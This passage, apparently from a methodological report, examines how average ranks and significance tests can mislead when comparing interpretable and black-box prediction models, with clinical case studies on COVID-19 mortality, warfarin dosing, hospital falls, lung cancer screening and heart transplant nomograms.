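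The ranking in the IGSR benchmark is just as easy to change. XGBoost ranks between the recurrent network and IGSR on the genomic data and below both on the other five datasets. Adding three more boosted-tree programs with exactly XGBoost's errors would push IGSR from fourth to seventh on the genomic data and leave the network second. IGSR's average rank would increase to 14/6 = 2.33, and the network, still at 2.17, would take first place. Popular boosted-tree programs often perform similarly, so a researcher could change the ranking this way unintentionally by trying to be thorough.

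Including weaker relatives of a new method can also widen its lead in average rank over an established rival. When the new method beats the rival, its relatives often do too, which pushes the rival further down. When the rival wins, the relatives finish below both, so the gap between them doesn't change. Three of IGSR's ten competitors, ZeroShot, ZeroOptim and ICL, are simpler language-model methods, and Saveliev and colleagues describe ICL as an ablation, a version with key parts removed. If these three are excluded and failures are still ranked just below the worst method that ran, ICSR's average rank improves from 4.17 to 19/6 = 3.17. IGSR stays at 1.17, so its lead over ICSR falls from 3.00 to 2.00.

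The ranking does not include the variant IGSR-Agent. If it did, the variant would come first with an average rank of 9.5/6 = 1.58, and IGSR's average would worsen to 10.5/6 = 1.75. IGSR would lose a full place on COVID-19, where its error is 5.01 × 10⁻⁸ and the variant's is 5.00 × 10⁻⁸.

### Comparing two methods at a time

Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared. The simplest is the sign test, which counts how many datasets each method wins. If the two methods are equally good, each dataset is like a coin toss, and the chance that one or the other wins all six is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031.

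| IGSR against | Wins | Losses | Sign test, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| DyNODE | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| XGBoost | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Transformer | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Recurrent network | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |

IGSR is significantly better than ICL by this test, though not by the Nemenyi test. The sign test ignores the size of each win. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test partly accounts for it by ranking the differences between the two methods from smallest to largest. When errors are in different units, ratios are a sensible measure of the difference. The table compares IGSR with the recurrent network.

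| Data | Larger error ÷ smaller | Better model | Rank of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, both treatments | 1.08 | network | 1 |
| COVID-19 | 1.17 | IGSR | 2 |
| Warfarin | 1.34 | IGSR | 3 |
| Genomic | 1.52 | network | 4 |
| Tumours, chemotherapy | 5.3 | IGSR | 5 |
| Tumours, untreated | 24 | IGSR | 6 |

The ranks of IGSR's wins add up to 2 + 3 + 5 + 6 = 16, and those of the network's wins add up to 1 + 4 = 5. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 31% of the time, so the data are compatible with no difference between them. With six datasets, the Wilcoxon test is significant at the 5% level only if the smaller sum is 0, so IGSR would have needed to win on all six.

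Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose replacing the critical difference diagram with a table of pairwise results, the Multiple Comparison Matrix. Each cell gives the average difference between two methods, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and the Wilcoxon p-value. In their example on 108 time-series datasets, the classifier MultiROCKET is more accurate than its predecessor ROCKET by 0.0119 on average, with 63 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses (p = 0.0023). These figures stay the same whatever other methods the researchers include. The matrix orders methods by average accuracy, which works for classifiers, but averaging squared errors would bring back the problem of differing units, so a study like the one on IGSR would need normalised errors or ratios.

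Researchers disagree about whether to correct pairwise tests for the number of comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues recommend doing so. If a study makes ten independent comparisons between equally good methods, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 40%. The Holm correction, a common remedy, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/10 = 0.005, the next below 0.05/9, and so on. But no p-value from six datasets can be below 0.031, so after the correction IGSR could not be significantly better than any of its ten rivals, even if it beat them all on every dataset. It would need at least nine datasets, and with nine it would have to beat a rival on all of them.

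Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues reject the correction because it again makes the verdict on two methods depend on which other methods are in the study. When they added different groups of four classifiers to the same four time-series classifiers, the Holm-corrected results for the original four followed four different patterns, depending on the group. They also note that a researcher who wants to report that a new method is "not significantly" worse than the best one only has to add enough methods to the study. Someone who wants to show that readable models lose no accuracy could do the same. A reasonable compromise is to name one or two main comparisons before running anything, such as the best equation against the best black box by validation score, and to treat all other p-values as descriptive.

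Another option is the Bayesian signed-rank test, which Benavoli and other researchers proposed and Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues describe. It estimates three probabilities: that method A is better by a margin the researcher chooses as meaningful, that B is, and that the difference is too small to matter. It can therefore support the conclusion that two models are practically equivalent, which a p-value cannot. For the classifiers ROCKET and InceptionTime, the test gives a 77.7% probability that ROCKET is meaningfully better, 17.3% that there is no meaningful difference, and 5% that InceptionTime is meaningfully better. A hospital comparing a points score with a neural network would want these probabilities, and it could choose a margin such as 0.01 in AUROC.

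### Why six datasets support little

In all these tests the sample size is the number of datasets, so running 25 seeds makes each error estimate more precise but does not increase the sample size. The tests also assume that the datasets are independent, but three of the six in the IGSR benchmark come from the same tumour simulator. Those three share a growth law, so a method that can represent V ln V has an advantage on all of them, and that advantage enters its average rank three times.

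A researcher could allow for this by averaging the three tumour ranks first and treating them as one dataset. In the ranking of all fifteen methods, IGSR would then have an average rank of (1.33 + 1 + 4 + 2)/4 = 2.08 and the recurrent network (1.67 + 2 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2.42. IGSR stays ahead by the same small margin, but XGBoost and the Transformer swap places. With four independent datasets, a method that beat another on all four would still have a two-sided sign-test p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

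With more problems, smaller differences in average rank become significant. LLM-SRBench has 128 problems, so with seven methods the critical difference is 2.949 × √(56/768) = 0.80. IGSR's average rank for error is 1.35 and IGSR-Agent's is 2.41, so the gap of 1.06 between first and second place is significant. These ranks are much better evidence that IGSR is a good equation finder than ranks over fewer problems would be. But all seven methods use a language model, so the ranks do not show how much accuracy an equation loses against a black box.

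An average rank over a large collection can still hide differences between fields. LLM-SR comes third overall on these problems, with an average rank of 3.71, but it is second in materials science (2.40) and sixth of seven in biology (5.13). A pharmacologist who relied on the overall rank would expect too much of LLM-SR. Billa and colleagues found a similar limit on their real datasets, where the order of the interpretable methods was fairly stable for numerical targets, but no stable order emerged for yes-or-no outcomes, which are the target in most clinical prediction.

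### Questions to ask of an average rank

- How many methods are in the ranking, and which ones? An average rank of 3 is excellent among 15 methods and middling among five. If the list has no black boxes, the rank cannot be used to estimate the accuracy cost.
- Do several of the methods belong to one family? If so, recalculate the ranks with one member of each family.
- Do the average ranks add up to k(k + 1)/2? For eleven methods the total should be 66. A lower total means that tied or failed methods received better places than they should have.
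- What happened to methods that could not run? The conclusion should hold both with and without the datasets on which they failed.
- How many independent sources do the data come from? Three extracts from one hospital's records are closer to one dataset than to three.
- How large are the gaps behind the ranks? A table of errors, or of differences in AUROC, should accompany the ranking.
- Does the order change with the metric, for example between AUROC and calibration?
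- Is there a dataset in the study that resembles the reader's own patients? Its row in the full results table is more useful than the average.

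## Results on patient records

There is far more published evidence on predicting yes-or-no outcomes from patient records than on forecasting tumour growth or drug concentrations. But researchers have mostly compared logistic regression with "machine learning", a label that covers transparent models such as single decision trees as well as black boxes, so the published differences in accuracy do not always measure how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model.

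### Logistic regression against machine learning

The best-known review, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019), covers 71 clinical studies published between January 2016 and August 2017 that fitted both kinds of model to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and eight events (such as deaths) per predictor. The AUROCs reported in 58 of the studies allowed 282 comparisons between the two kinds of model.

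The reviewers then checked each comparison for five problems. One was biased or unclear validation, such as tuning a model on all the data, including the test patients. The other four were differences in how the two sides selected variables, handled continuous variables, chose candidate predictors or corrected for rare outcomes. A comparison was rated at low risk of bias only if it had none of these problems.

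Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, they compared the models on a logit scale, ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)). The last column shows what their results would mean if logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.75.

| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning minus logistic regression, logit scale | AUROC of machine learning if logistic regression has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
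| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |

Machine learning was better on average only where the comparison was flawed or poorly described. Leaked test data helps a flexible model more than a rigid one, which would explain the pattern. But the interval for the remaining comparisons is wide enough to include an advantage of about 0.03 for either approach.

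The average also understates how well black-box models can predict. Thirty of the 71 studies used single classification trees, which a person can read and which did worse than the other machine learning methods. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used only one hidden layer. Logistic regression was also at a disadvantage, since only seven studies checked whether any predictor had a curved relationship with the outcome. Fifty-six studies did not address calibration and only one used a decision curve, so the review does not show whether logistic regression or machine learning would have given patients better risk estimates.

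Reviews of single conditions report similar results. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention* covers a procedure that opens blocked heart arteries. Machine learning predicted major bleeding and a combined measure of serious cardiac events marginally better than traditional risk scores did. However, every included study had a high risk of bias, and researchers had tested only one of the algorithms on outside data.

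*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict when reopening a stroke patient's artery will fail to help. It reports a mean AUROC of 0.83 for regression models (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for machine learning models (range 0.65 to 0.98). These averages come from different studies with different patients, so the 0.02 difference doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. The wide range for machine learning is probably due to small samples.

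Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, argue that researchers should stop looking for a universal winner and work on getting better data. They note that clinical datasets tend to be small and noisy, with a few predictors that doctors already know to matter, and that these conditions favour logistic regression. One study they cite found that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events per predictor as logistic regression to perform stably. Their article is a viewpoint and reports no new experiments. Logistic regression has sample-size problems too, since 73% of the logistic regression models in another review they cite had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

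### Predicting when an event will happen

Doctors often want to know when an event will occur as well as whether it will, and survival models predict both. These models are usually scored by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient whose event came first. Shamsutdinova, Stamate and Stahl, in *Balancing accuracy and Interpretability*, compared Cox models with two black boxes, a random forest and a neural network called DeepHit, on six clinical datasets. They used nested cross-validation, repeated ten times, and tuned both black boxes. The table shows the better Cox model (either plain or with a lasso penalty, which removes weak predictors) and the better black box.

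| Outcome | Patients | Events | Predictors | Cox | Black box | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes in older English people | 5,957 | 456 | 13 | 0.752 | 0.747 | −0.005 |
| Death of patients with diabetic foot ulcers | 253 | 92 | 10 | 0.724 | 0.718 | −0.006 |
| Death after a heart attack | 500 | 215 | 16 | 0.772 | 0.769 | −0.002 |
| Death of severely ill hospital patients | 8,873 | 6,036 | 14 | 0.572 | 0.609 | +0.038 |
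| Alzheimer's disease, with imaging data | 285 | 34 | 55 | 0.712 | 0.773 | +0.061 |
| Death from head and neck cancer, with imaging data | 451 | 56 | 107 | 0.611 | 0.719 | +0.108 |

The loss in accuracy is about zero on three datasets and substantial on the other three, two of which include measurements from scans. The choice of white-box model also matters. On the Alzheimer's data, the plain Cox model had a C-index of only 0.558 because it fitted 55 predictors to 34 events. Adding a lasso penalty closed almost three quarters of the accuracy gap.

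The severely ill patients are the most interesting case because their data include only 14 ordinary predictors. Both Cox models assume that log-risk changes linearly with each predictor. This assumption fits measurements such as temperature and blood pressure badly, because they are dangerous at both extremes. An additive survival model that allows curves might close much of the gap, but the study did not include one.

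Shamsutdinova and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for all three datasets where the random forest performed better. Those p-values are too small, especially for a dataset with 34 events, because they are calculated as if ten reshufflings of the same patients were independent evidence.

They also blended the two kinds of model as (1 − λ) × Cox + λ × black box and estimated λ, the black box's share, from the data. In the blend with the random forest, λ averaged 0.14 for diabetes and 0.20 for heart attacks, but was above 0.70 for the severely ill patients and for head and neck cancer. A hospital could use λ as a quick test of whether a black box adds anything to the model it already has.

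### Tables from outside medicine

Large general benchmarks cover more datasets, but most of those datasets do not describe patients. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand, from more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used public collection of datasets. Kruschel and colleagues reached a similar result for additive models after an extensive search over settings for both the additive and the complex models.

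Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with one another, so their study does not measure the accuracy gap to black-box models, but it does help in choosing an interpretable one. On 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, naive Bayes did poorly, and the other methods overlapped heavily. The researchers also tried to predict the best method from properties of the dataset, such as its size, the overlap between the two classes and the balance of outcomes. This worked for numerical targets but failed for yes-or-no outcomes, so a hospital predicting a yes-or-no outcome has to try several interpretable models on its own data.

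### COVID-19

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers published a points score and a tiny decision tree for predicting which hospital patients would die. The points score, the 4C Mortality Score (2020), came from a UK study of more than 57,000 patients. It adds up points for eight facts available on admission: age, sex, number of other illnesses, breathing rate, blood oxygen, consciousness, and blood levels of urea and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. On later patients its AUROC was 0.77 and its calibration was excellent. Boosted trees fitted to the same data ranked patients only marginally better.

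Yan and colleagues (2020) built a decision tree from the records of 485 patients in Wuhan. It uses at most three blood measurements per patient. If lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged cells release, is below 365 units per litre, the tree predicts survival. Otherwise it predicts survival if C-reactive protein is below 41.2 mg per litre, or if lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of white blood cells. It predicts death for everyone else. Yan and colleagues reported an accuracy above 90%.

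Teams in New York, the Netherlands and France soon tried the tree on their own patients, and all found it much less accurate. One reason is that Yan and colleagues had built it from each patient's last blood sample, when dying patients already had very abnormal values. Doctors need a prediction on admission, when the values are less extreme. The French patients were in intensive care, where most people have high readings on the tree's first two tests, so it predicts death much too often.

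The tree was easy to test because it was readable, though that did not make it correct. Any hospital with three routine blood results could apply the published thresholds within minutes. A neural network trained on the same data would probably have had the same timing problem, and outside teams would have needed its trained weights to test it.

### Lung cancer

Lung cancer screening programmes use risk models to decide which smokers to invite for a CT scan. The first large US trial invited people by age and smoking history alone. A logistic regression called PLCOm2012, published in 2013, uses 11 predictors, including education, body mass index, family history and detailed smoking history, and has an AUROC of about 0.80. When it selected a similar number of people as the trial's rule, it included 83% of those who developed lung cancer within six years, compared with 71% for the rule. Both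 are white-box models, so the improvement did not reduce transparency.

Machine learning has mostly matched such models on questionnaire data. Callender and colleagues (2023) combined several algorithms using only age, years of smoking and pack-years (packs per day times years). Their model discriminated about as well as established models that need much longer questionnaires.

*Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* reviewed 12 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression to predict survival in patients with lung cancer, and rated three as having a high risk of bias. In all three, the machine learning and logistic regression models used different predictors, so a difference in performance could come entirely from the extra information rather than the algorithm.

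### Warfarin doses

Predicting a warfarin dose differs from the concentration task in the benchmark by Saveliev and colleagues because the target is the weekly dose that eventually keeps a patient's clotting in the desired range, and each patient contributes one row to the table. In 2009 an international consortium gathered data on about 5,000 such patients and tried many methods, including neural networks, regression trees and support vector machines. The consortium published an ordinary linear regression for the square root of the dose because it predicted about as well as any of the other methods.

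When the regression included two genes that affect the response to warfarin, its average error was about 8.5 mg a week. Without the genes, the error was about 10 mg, and with the same standard dose for everyone it was 13 mg. Adding information about the patient improved the prediction far more than changing the algorithm did.

Even that gain may not help patients. In a US trial published in 2013, doctors chose starting doses for about 1,000 patients using a formula that either included or left out the genes. Both groups spent 45% of the first month with their clotting in the desired range. A 1.4 mg weekly difference between a readable model and a black box would be just as unlikely to matter, since doctors adjust the dose after every blood test.

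### Falls in hospital

The clearest recent case of a black box outperforming an interpretable model on ordinary clinical data is in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2026). Nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals score patients' fall risk on 18 yes-or-no items. A total of 6 puts a patient in the moderate category, and 13 in the high category. The researchers kept the items and cut-offs but chose new weights by optimisation. They required that no weight be negative and that, for example, being over 80 never count for less than being over 70.

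| Model | 18 items | 18 items and 22 further variables |
|---|---|---|
| Current score | 0.86 | — |
| Constrained score | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| XGBoost | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The constrained score's AUROC is 0.03 lower than XGBoost's. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to how many flagged patients are truly high-risk, is 0.07 lower (0.85 versus 0.92). The 22 extra variables from the patient record added only 0.01 to either model.

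These figures measure how well the models predict risk labels based on the care patients received, not how well they predict falls. Only 498 of 54,207 admissions included a fall, and nurses take precautions with patients who seem likely to fall, so recorded falls are a poor measure of the underlying risk. The researchers labelled patients high-risk if they received at least six intensive precautions, such as a bed alarm or constant observation, in each three-day window over half of the stay, and low-risk if they received no more than one. They left most patients in between out of the AUROC calculation.

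XGBoost's lead therefore means that it better reproduces nurses' decisions, which partly depend on the items in the score. A flexible model can learn local habits in ordering bed alarms, but that wouldn't help it predict falls anywhere.

The published counts allow a rough check against real falls. They cover every admission, including the ones in between.

| Risk category | Current score: falls | Current score: no fall | New score: falls | New score: no fall |
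|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | 17,738 | 38 | 17,983 |
| Moderate | 277 | 28,856 | 211 | 22,804 |
| High | 183 | 7,115 | 249 | 12,922 |

The high category of the new score (the version with the extra variables) includes 66 more patients who fell and 5,807 more who did not than that of the current score. An AUROC calculated from the three categories is 0.69 for the current score and 0.68 for the new one. This calculation is crude because it ignores differences within a category and because precautions prevented some falls among the patients with the highest scores. Still, the increase from 0.86 to 0.91 on the researchers' labels does not appear when the scores are compared with actual falls.

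Readers might have suspected this from the new weights. The current score gives five points for a fall in the six months before admission, while the optimised scores give none. Few clinicians would accept that a recent fall does not help predict another, and they could see the zero in the published table. In XGBoost the same oddity would be harder to see because it would be spread over a hundred trees.

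### Why the gap is often small

Because outcomes are partly random, even a perfect model has limited accuracy. If half of all patients have a 5% risk of death and the other half 15%, a model that predicts every patient's exact risk has an AUROC of only 0.64, because many deaths occur by chance in the low-risk half. A single yes-or-no question that identifies which half a patient belongs to also reaches 0.64, so a neural network could not do better.

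Clinical data often look like this. In the heart transplant study described below, 10% of patients died within a year, and five very different models had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.65.

Often a few variables also contain most of the information, and the rest mostly repeat it. The 4C score uses eight variables, and the falls models barely improved when the number of inputs more than doubled.

Both conditions enlarge the Rashomon set of near-best models. For a class of models F, a loss L (such as the share of wrong predictions) and a tolerance ε, the set is

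R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where f* is the model with the lowest loss. If f* has an error of 20% and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F with an error of up to 21%. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, states the practical result: on tabular data, most algorithms have similar accuracy.

Models in the set can still disagree about individual patients. Two scores with the same AUROC may give one person risks of 8% and 20%, and a doctor would act differently on each. Hu and colleagues describe the same problem within a single method, where refitting to another sample of the same size can substantially change a patient's predicted risk. Small datasets make this worse. The choice of model can therefore matter to a given patient even when the average gap is near zero.

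### When the gap grows

The gap grows when the useful information lies in patterns across many raw values that mean little individually. A CT scan, for example, has millions of pixels, and no short formula works on them. Sybil, a neural network published in 2023, estimates the risk of lung cancer over the next six years from one low-dose CT scan. On held-out patients from the US screening trial, its AUROC for cancer within a year was 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the questionnaire models. Part of the difference comes from tumours already visible in the scan, and the two figures come from different patients and time spans.

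A hospital can still combine such a network with a readable model, for example by adding the network's output as an item in a points score. Readers can then see how the total is computed, but not how the network produced its item. *Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that neural networks for images can themselves be made much more interpretable without losing accuracy. For example, a network might compare part of an image with stored examples, which a person can check, but it would still not be a white-box model in the strict sense.

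In 2018 a team at Google trained neural networks on the complete electronic records, including free-text notes, of about 216,000 patients. At one of the two hospitals studied, the networks predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.85 for a conventional early-warning score. A logistic regression that used the same records, reported in the supplement, reached about 0.93. Most of the gap therefore came from the extra data and only about 0.02 from the network, although a regression with thousands of inputs is also hard to interpret.

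Large samples also help flexible models. In simulations with curved or interacting effects, Shamsutdinova and colleagues found that black-box models beat the Cox model with about 500 or more patients, and needed between 1,000 and 5,000 to reach their full advantage. When the effects were linear, the Cox model stayed ahead at every sample size, though its lead shrank as the sample grew.

### Tabular foundation models

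Readable models have faced little competition from black boxes on small samples, but a new kind of black box, the tabular foundation model, could change that. It is a neural network that its developers train in advance on a very large number of tables. To make a prediction for a new patient, TabPFN, the best-known example, takes the hospital's whole training table as input together with the new patient's row. The network has already learned from other tables what plausible relationships look like, and its weights stay fixed, so it needs no training on the hospital's data.

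*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) describes how quickly tabular foundation models have grown. A study in *Nature* found that TabPFN v2 outperformed all previous methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. TabICL handles up to 500,000 rows and TabPFN 3 up to a million. The older clinical comparisons do not include such models, so they may understate the accuracy cost of interpretable models on small datasets. However, noisy outcomes limit the accuracy of foundation models just as they limit that of other models.

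Models like TabPFN also raise a privacy problem that a points score does not. A score contains only its weights, but these models need earlier patients' records, or something computed from them, each time they make a prediction. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues rate foundation models on six criteria, including privacy, interpretability, fairness and the amount of data needed. They apply the ratings to iron deficiency screening and heart failure prediction, and the ranking of the models changes with each task's priorities.

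Foundation models might also help to build readable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using them to choose which pairs of features an additive model should include. The rule-writing method of Xu and colleagues gives a language model statistical summaries of the training data and asks it for medical knowledge about each variable, such as sensible thresholds. The language model writes a short program of if-then rules or points, then revises it in small edits based on its errors. The clearest advantages appeared with few patients or very rare outcomes, where black-box models usually perform poorly.

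### Turning a black box into a nomogram

A nomogram is a printed chart that gives points for each value of each predictor and converts the total into a risk. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) tested PRiSM, a method that derives a nomogram from an existing model, on data from 50,356 heart transplants in the United States. They trained the models on operations from 2000 to 2016, tuned them on 2017 to 2019 and tested them on 2020 to 2022. Practice had changed in the meantime, and the share of recipients in intensive care before the transplant had risen from 29.5% to 55.1%.

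PRiSM first computes how the black box's prediction changes with each predictor, averaged over the values of all the others in the data. It does the same for every pair, which gives 253 candidate curves and surfaces for 22 predictors. A lasso regression on the patients' actual outcomes then chooses which of these to keep in the nomogram and how much weight each receives. The nomogram leaves out any effect that involves three or more predictors at once.

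The researchers decided in advance that the nomogram had to keep at least 90% of the amount by which the original model's AUROC exceeded 0.5. For a model with an AUROC of 0.646, the minimum is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.146 = 0.631, which allows a loss of up to 0.015. The entire confidence interval had to be above this minimum.

Nomograms from all five source models passed. Three of the sources were black boxes (a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost), and the other two were a logistic regression and a published points score. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.003 to +0.011, and the nomograms had between 9 and 30 terms. None of the shorter versions, which had 5 to 11 terms, passed at first, and only two passed after the researchers relearned the curves from the patients' outcomes.

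Pigot and colleagues also trained additive models directly on the same patients, without a black box. An explainable boosting machine reached an AUROC of 0.647 and a standard additive model 0.645, while the best of the five source models had 0.646. The additive models were therefore about as accurate as the best source model on this task. The boosting machine needed 42 terms, so the 30-term nomogram from the neural network is shorter, and a 10-term version showed no detectable difference from it in AUROC. However, the study set no margin for calling these models equivalent.

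Translation makes most sense for a hospital that already uses a black-box model and wants to inspect or replace it without starting again. The nomogram is also limited by the data. Every model in the study, including the additive ones, ranked Black recipients less accurately than White recipients, with an AUROC 0.030 to 0.069 lower, and translation did not change this.
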